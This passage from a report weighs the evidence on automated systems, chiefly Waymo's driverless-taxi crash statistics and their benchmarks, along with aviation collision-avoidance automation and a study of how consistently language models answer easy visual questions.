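Firms also run trading programs in a test copy of an exchange, where they can check that a program stays within its limits, handles missing prices and stops on command. European Union rules on algorithmic trading require tests away from the live market, followed by a release with preset limits on trading. The limited release is the first chance to see how real traders respond, although they may not react to small orders as they would to full-sized ones.

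### Repeated trials of general-purpose models

Large language models can now attempt many tasks that nobody designed them for, so an organisation might consider one for a control room or a trading desk. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently these models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four close variants of one problem. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times.

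The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, which also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

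If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

Average accuracy hides this distinction. Two systems that give instructions to aircraft could each be right 97% of the time. If one makes its errors at random, asking it again would expose most of them. If the other is wrong whenever two aircraft have similar call signs, asking again would produce the same wrong answer, and an airport with many similar call signs would face this problem every day. Checking the answers with a second model might not help either. In one of the families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, much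 as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

The study does not show that people are more reliable. Four people tried the original question in each family once, and they were right 90.8% of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeats. The researchers also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the models' error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The kind of error is still a concern for anyone who wants a general-purpose model to watch a road or a radar screen, because 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, and more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

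### Missing situations and simulator errors

Before its San Francisco launch, Waymo compared its scenarios with what had happened in road testing. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions from moments when a test driver had taken over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter. In 46 of these, a vehicle was leaving a parking space or driveway.

Waymo added the missing cases, but a quarter is a large share to have missed after more than ten years of road testing, especially since cars leave driveways every day. One review cannot show how much is still missing or whether the share is falling. Road testing also reveals only the situations that test drivers encounter, and Waymo's cars later had trouble with school buses and construction zones.

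The simulator can also be wrong about situations it does include. In the Chandler study, it reproduced the average performance of the car's sensors, not the full range. The car avoided some crashes only narrowly, so slightly later detection could have led to a collision. Repeating each case five times never changed whether there was a crash, but every repeat used the same reconstruction and would have shared any error in it.

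Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. Because the car may hit something, Waymo can run these track tests only with soft targets such as mannequins. The check therefore provides no direct evidence about collisions with other vehicles, which are the threat in about half of the scenarios.

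Simulated people are even harder to check. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared crash scenarios generated by different programs with records of real crashes. Real drivers braked harder as the collision approached, but in two of the programs vehicles mostly sped up. A self-driving car tuned on such traffic might learn to swerve around a driver who would have stopped.

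## The crash record of driverless cars

In simulation, Waymo's software avoided most serious crashes. Its taxis have now driven far enough on public roads to check that result for injuries, but not yet for deaths. Almost all the evidence concerns Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and three colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo, wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025) that they knew of no other operator that had released both crash and mileage data for its driverless fleet.

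### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets with a human benchmark for the same areas and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

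| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark predicts, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The largest reduction was at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with a predicted 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can always stop at a red light but has little control over the driver behind it.

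The percentages have been stable. Three months earlier, after about 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% in serious-injury crashes, 82% in airbag crashes and 82% in all injury crashes. But these percentages are cumulative, so they change slowly. Waymo's two sets of figures imply roughly 30 injury crashes between April and June. If there had been twice as many, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Finding out whether a recent software update made the cars worse therefore requires looking at the latest months separately.

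### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts with police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts as two because each of them has had a crash, just as a collision between a taxi and a human driver counts as one for the taxi. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

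Waymo next adjusts for where its taxis drive within each county, with a method from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. The method divides the map into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. If λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s, and mₛ is the number of miles that Waymo drove there, the benchmark is:

Σ(mₛ × λₛ) / Σmₛ

Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles in the suburbs and four times per million miles downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 2.8, the rate those same drivers would have if they drove where the taxis do. In data up to mid-2024, this weighting raised the San Francisco benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. It raised the Phoenix benchmark by 12% to 20%, while the change in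 Los Angeles ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, but only in the "any reported injury" row of the table. There is no comparable estimate for airbag crashes, and Waymo leaves the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks uncorrected, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

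Both adjustments usually favour Waymo, and Waymo's own staff designed the weighting, but the adjustments account for only part of the reduction in injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Lowering the benchmark further, by the largest weighting effect that Chen and colleagues found, brings the reduction down to about 61%.

### Three serious crashes against 58

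Waymo's cars had 94.8% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that the cars had three and the benchmark predicts 58. By the Poisson method described earlier, a count of three is consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, or 1% to 15% of the benchmark. The reduction is therefore somewhere between 85% and 99%.

This interval assumes that the benchmark is right to predict 58 serious crashes. About 33 of those come from San Francisco, where the benchmark rate for serious crashes is almost four times Phoenix's, so an error there would affect the whole result. But outside San Francisco, Waymo had one serious crash where the benchmark predicts about 25. Even if we replace that count of one with the upper limit of its confidence interval, the reduction is still 78%.

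The count of three could also rise, because Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports and sets a case aside as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report before publication. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

We cannot tell from this record whether the cars kill fewer people. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury figure and does not yet report them separately. At the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. By the zero-failure rule, only a record with no deaths could show a difference, and then only barely. Waymo argues that its cars are likely to cause fewer deaths because they avoid leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. This is an inference from the cars' design and from data on less severe crashes rather than from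 a count of deaths.

### An independent count

The most important outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS result mentioned earlier. It used a different method and human benchmark. The main problem was that driverless-car companies report far more than human drivers do. Until June 2025, NHTSA's reporting order covered any physical contact, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

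The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates into 977 incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or involved no real crash, which left 736 that they could assess. They then read each company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which ordinary cars don't have. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They counted 159 crashes, or 22%, as ones a reasonable person would have reported, including every crash they marked "maybe".

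Of these police-reportable crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers did, but the reduction is still 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city.

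Teoh and colleagues checked their coding by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as maybe reportable and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their count was probably too high. It was more likely too low, because the last group is by far the largest. Its 16% amounts to about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes involved the police, and Waymo still has an advantage, but the reduction is 59% instead of 68%. This correction is rough, because police may attend a minor bump without filing a report.

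In two-vehicle crashes over the study's 50 million miles, the driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often, although the uncertainty range for that figure just includes no difference. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in seven further crashes, and counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the reduction to about 72%.

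Waymo's longer record has nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected. Cyclists appear to be an exception in the shorter record, where Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with them, a rate 19% above the human one. That is much weaker evidence, with an interval running from 62% below the human rate to well over three times that rate.

### Why the San Francisco figures differ

The two analyses agree that Waymo's cars crash less, but they rank the cities in nearly opposite order.

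| City | Police-reportable crashes (Teoh) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference (Teoh) | Injury crashes (Waymo's own figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 84% lower |

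Waymo had driven only 0.56 million miles in Austin, too few to show whether it crashes more or less often than people do. It had two crashes there, and at the human rate it would have had 1.9, a difference that IIHS rounds to 4% in its press release. That record is consistent with a crash rate 87% lower than the human rate or one more than three times as high.

The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes. Much of the gap arises because Waymo's 90% figure covers only injury crashes, while the 35% figure also includes crashes that damaged only property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 1.27 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 76% lower.

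The remaining crashes are mostly minor, and San Francisco's records of minor human crashes look incomplete. By Teoh's figures, drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes almost as often as those in Phoenix, but barely half as many crashes in total. Injuries occur in 53% of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. Reporting laws account for part of the contrast with Phoenix, since drivers must report damage above $300 in Arizona but only above $1,000 in California. Chen and colleagues also note that some Californian police agencies pass on few or no records of crashes without injuries. In *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), Streetsblog SF also suspects inconsistent reporting. If the share of crashes with injuries were the same in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, the 35% would become 47%.

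The benchmarks also cover different places. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis work. The human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark and 1.27 in Teoh's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 for geography and other choices about data. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but it depends on more modelling, and an outside team should test it before anyone relies on the 90% figure. Waymo's injury-crash rate is still 47% lower in a deliberately harsh comparison, which uses the broader count of its own injury crashes and Teoh's lower human rate.

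Chance and poor mileage data add to the doubt. A count of 25 crashes is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%. The official estimate of miles driven by humans in the region also rose 29% in 2024, possibly because of an error. If the estimate is too high, it makes the human crash rate look lower than it is.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a way to measure crashes that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re has led two studies with Waymo that compare claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Such a claim usually means that somebody blames the car or its driver, so counting claims comes closer to measuring fault than counting every crash does.

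The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims per mile and no injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92% less frequent. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for injury when the comparison was with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

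These results agree well with the crash counts and come from a different kind of record. However, Waymo employees co-wrote both studies with Swiss Re's researchers, and the second study covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

### Crash types and empty cars

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Jang used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police reports, then compared the mix of crashes for 2021 to 2024. Because the method doesn't need mileage data, it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. It cannot show how often the cars crash, since a fleet with twice as many crashes as human drivers in every category would have the same mix.

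Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The finding about turns is less certain because the official data provide no direct way to check how accurately the language model recognised them.

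In rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. This comparison uses how often a car is hit from behind as a rough measure of how much it drives. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that such methods suit driverless cars, because their driving style may change how often others hit them. A car that braked abruptly would be hit from behind more often, and the ratio would make it look safer than it is. This is less of a concern for Waymo, because the IIHS study found no increase per mile in crashes where another driver hit the taxi from behind.

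Jang's work also exposed a weakness in the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, given only the descriptions, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of them. Jang concluded that the model's answers reflected the companies' framing, and used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of text, which may influence human readers in the same way.

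A driverless taxi often has nobody on board who could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that among crashes above a fixed level of severity, 28.1% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 65.6% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 43.8%. This narrowed the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap.

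Jang's 42% figure covers all companies and measures how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen, so it should not be subtracted from Waymo's crash reductions. A fairer adjustment is to assume that every Waymo car carried passengers and that injury crashes rose in the proportion Jang found, from 28.1 to 43.8. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would then be about 72% instead of 82%. This is only an approximation, because passenger trips may also differ from empty ones in route, speed and time of day.

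Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with no one inside to be hurt, which explains part of the fall in injuries. Waymo gives two answers to this. The first is that its figures include injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, whom an empty taxi can hurt as badly as a full one. The second is that airbag crashes fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The second answer is stronger because empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag crashes.

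Empty trips do add traffic, but by the earlier break-even arithmetic, a taxi with 18% of the human injury-crash rate could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before total injury crashes rose. Waymo understates this margin when it replies that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80%.

### Which drivers, and which roads

Critics also object to using the human average as a standard. Koopman has long argued that it includes drunk drivers and old cars, and the headline in Streetsblog SF calls the human bar "way too low". *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) makes the same complaint about the industry's comparisons in general. Teoh and colleagues accept part of this, writing that crashing less often than people do does not by itself make a driverless service safe. They also distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive.

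Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are, drunk drivers included, and that a crash rate for sober drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober. This is a fair account of the data, but a regulator might still want to know whether the taxi is better than a careful driver. The size of the reduction partly answers that question. If impaired drivers caused half of the 58 serious crashes in the benchmark, removing those crashes would leave 29, and Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer. To match Waymo on all injury crashes, careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average. On the IIHS measure, which includes minor crashes, they would have to be only about three times as safe, and some groups of drivers may well be.

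Newer cars have fewer crashes, but the difference is far too little to explain a reduction of around 90%. Their better brakes and warning systems help no matter who is driving, yet Swiss Re's figures imply that drivers of recent models had only about 15% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

The comparison leaves out freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data before the researchers excluded them. Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have already published human crash rates for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, which will make it harder for the company to choose a convenient standard later. None of the five areas gets much snow, so snow doesn't skew the present comparison, but the results don't show how safe the cars would be in a Minneapolis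 winter.

Time of day probably makes Waymo's crash record look worse in comparisons with human drivers. People crash more per mile late at night, and 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests, but does not prove, that the taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do. Chen and colleagues could test the effect only in San Francisco, with traffic data from 2016. Adjusting for time of day changed the human benchmark there by between −2% and +16%.

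### Remote staff and company data

When a Waymo car meets a confusing scene, it can send a request for help to a person in a remote centre. Some people conclude from this that the cars are not really autonomous. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an outside auditor found its programme in line with good industry practice.

The crash rate measures the performance of the cars and their remote staff together. It is good evidence for replacing the driver in the seat with this arrangement, but not for expecting the software to do as well without remote help. The San Francisco power cut showed that the staff can become a bottleneck when many cars need them at once. The federal data do not help separate the software's contribution from the staff's. NHTSA's form uses a single category for people who give a car guidance and people who steer it remotely,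 and Teoh and colleagues want it to distinguish them.

Another objection is that the mileage figures come from Waymo itself, even in the IIHS study. Teoh and Kidd are independent of the company, but they wrote a checklist for studies of this kind with several Waymo researchers.

Waymo has less control over the crash counts than over the mileage. Federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and NHTSA can investigate if reports seem to be missing. Waymo also publishes the case numbers and a breakdown of its miles by location, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the true reduction in injury crashes would still be about 80%. To hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers, it would have had to invent more than four fifths of its miles.

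Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if somebody alleges that the car contributed. It would count a crash in which another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo taxi, but not one in which a cyclist swerved around the taxi and hit a van. Police data omit untouched vehicles too, so the rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike. But it could hide harm if driverless cars confuse other road users more often than human drivers do.

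### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo's record can't be assumed to hold for other driverless cars. Cruise ran a rival service in San Francisco until October 2023, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared both companies with human ride-hail drivers in the city. Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate and Cruise's was well above it, even though the two companies had the same kind of permit. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and the counts included very minor contacts.

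Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other companies, because NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not miles driven. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of them police-reportable, but it had not published the mileage needed to judge whether ten is good or bad. Comparing its share of police-reportable crashes with the 22% across all companies does not help, since a company can lower its share by reporting more minor crashes.

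Jang's comparison offers a little information about these companies. Even when it leaves out the dominant operator, the automated car was the one behind in rear-end crashes only about once for every seven times it was in front. But the interval is wide, from zero to nearly one in two, and the result doesn't show how many crashes these companies' cars had.

Tesla's best-known figures are for its supervised system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for this system, compared with about 0.23 million for the human benchmark. The system's figure measures the software and the driver together, so the driver may have prevented some collisions. The benchmark also includes many older cars without modern safety equipment, and the paper suggests comparing the system with Teslas that people drive themselves. These figures are not evidence about Tesla's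 robotaxis. To judge those, the public would need crash and mileage data from driving without a person in charge.

Chinese companies such as Baidu run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where NHTSA's reporting order does not apply. Neither the IIHS study nor Jang's covers those fleets, so these sources don't show how safe they are relative to local drivers. Any mileage the companies announce is not enough to make that comparison, which also requires crash counts and a benchmark from Chinese roads.

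Better reporting rules could close much of the gap in the United States. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want one clear record per crash, with injuries rated on the scale police already use. Three researchers read every description of 736 crashes by hand, a method Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as the fleets grow.

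## The service record of automation in aviation and finance

Automatic systems have guided pilots and placed stock-market orders for decades, much longer than driverless taxis have been in service. In aviation, three systems each overrule or replace the pilot in one narrow task. TCAS issues commands for avoiding other aircraft, Auto GCAS pulls a fighter jet away from the ground, and Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft in an emergency. Trading programs have taken over a much larger share of the work in finance.

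### How TCAS chooses a command

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart. After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last-resort backup that works independently of the controller. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains its logic. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, calculates each one's distance and altitude from the reply, and projects both flight paths forward at constant speed. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it gives a traffic advisory, which is only a warning. If the threat grows, it gives a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend".

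To select a command, TCAS first calculates the results of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance. When both aircraft have TCAS, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that the aircraft move in opposite directions.

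Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. The rate of such collisions for jet airliners has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours. At 75 million flight hours a year, that is roughly one collision every nine years. But radar, transponders and controllers' procedures also improved over this period, so TCAS does not explain the whole fall.

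### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both from two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual part of his conflict alarm. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

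| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts instructing the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
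| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The TCAS commands had come on time. At 21:34:56 the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles per second, which left 35 seconds, the threshold TCAS uses at high altitude. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS command, so both aircraft descended.

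Following either the controller or TCAS consistently would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, they would have moved apart. If the Boeing had carried no TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The rules did not settle whether TCAS or the controller had priority. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's clearance, but it also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual called obeying the controller one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues also see a weakness in the TCAS logic, which works poorly when pilots do not behave as assumed. TCAS kept commanding the Tupolev to climb while both aircraft descended side by side.

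Three months later, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, pilots must now do so unless it would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground proximity warnings still take priority. Once a crew reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

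Pilots still often fail to comply. In a radar study that EUROCONTROL published in 2022, pilots were correctly following only 55% of initial commands after eight seconds. In the other cases they reacted too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all. Airbus now offers an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre. All A350s and A380s have it, and in September 2021 about a third of A330s and of the A320 family were using it. The pilot can still fly the manoeuvre by hand.

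### Why TCAS gives no commands near the ground

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the airliner's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) had worked as designed. It warned the crew about 20 seconds before the collision but didn't tell them how to avoid it, because TCAS issues no such commands below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers had accepted this limit to reduce nuisance alerts.

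The investigators then simulated the same encounter with TCAS's successor, ACAS Xa, and found that lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. This is good evidence about one encounter, but a lower limit would also produce more unnecessary commands to crews about to land. The NTSB has therefore asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit is feasible.

ACAS Xa makes the trade-off between collisions and false alarms more explicit than TCAS does, which uses a long list of hand-written rules. Its engineers assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing a command. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision. For each combination of altitudes, climb rates and time remaining, it calculated which command had the lowest expected penalty. The aircraft stores the results in a table and looks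 up the command in flight. The penalties determine how many unnecessary commands pilots receive for each collision avoided.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. Pilots do this when they lose their bearings, concentrate too hard on a target or pass out in a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control in such cases.

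The aircraft carries a digital map of the terrain. Software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with the ground ahead. The system intervenes only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

The designers also limited nuisance activations by having the system act this late. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot already intends to pull up. An automatic recovery doesn't need to allow for reaction time, so it can wait until almost any pilot who was going to pull up would have done so. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Defence Blog reports that the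 pilot can also override the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it includes a later case. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy in some cases. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one in which a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and his aircraft rolled upright and recovered without him.

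The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. A count of saves cannot confirm that figure, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. A fuller assessment would compare ground collisions per flight hour before and after the change and count unnecessary activations. Even so, a dozen saves are strong evidence that the system prevents deaths.

### The first emergency autoland

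Garmin's Autoland picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. Its main purpose is to save passengers whose only pilot can no longer fly.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to the Denver area. McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that the system engaged after the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure. According to King Air Magazine, the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only in February 2025. The technology therefore does not require a new aircraft design.

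According to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025), the operator said that both pilots remained conscious and capable. Early reports had suggested that they had become incapacitated. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. There were no passengers.

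The landing shows that Autoland can work outside tests, but not that it saved anyone, since the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. It is also weak evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the calculation used earlier for the three simulator crews. For now, confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from the testing done before its approval.

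### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airliners have gained automation in stages. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares four generations of jets. Its figures for generations 3 and 4 are averages for the ten years to 2025. The figures for generations 1 and 2 are the last ten-year averages before those jets became rare.

| Generation | First service | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
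|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, with limits that prevent stalls and other dangerous states | 0.04 |

The earlier jets also flew in a different era. Airlines made crew teamwork training standard in the 1980s, as generation 3 jets were arriving, and engines, airports, weather forecasts and regulation were improving too. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

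Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same ten years removes only some of these differences. Generation 4 jets are newer on average, and the airlines that buy new aircraft may also spend more on training and maintenance. Many accidents have little to do with the cockpit. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025 involved generation 3 jets, but newer flight controls would probably not have prevented one of them, the Washington collision.

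The accident rates also depend on how Airbus classifies aircraft and accidents. It puts the 737 MAX, with its two crashes, in generation 3. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Including that crash would raise the generation 4 rate by less than 0.01 per million flights, since generation 4 jets made well over 100 million flights in the decade.

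Better evidence comes from the kinds of accident that each technology targets. Fatal accidents in which pilots lost control in flight were 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3, while accidents in which the aircraft ran off the runway fell by 60%. The limits on dangerous manoeuvres are designed specifically to prevent loss of control. General improvements in training or maintenance would not obviously produce the same difference, so automation probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. Airbus has an interest in this conclusion, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. All these jets had pilots on board, so their record supports giving crews better automation but does not show how the automation would perform without them.

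### What trading programs improved

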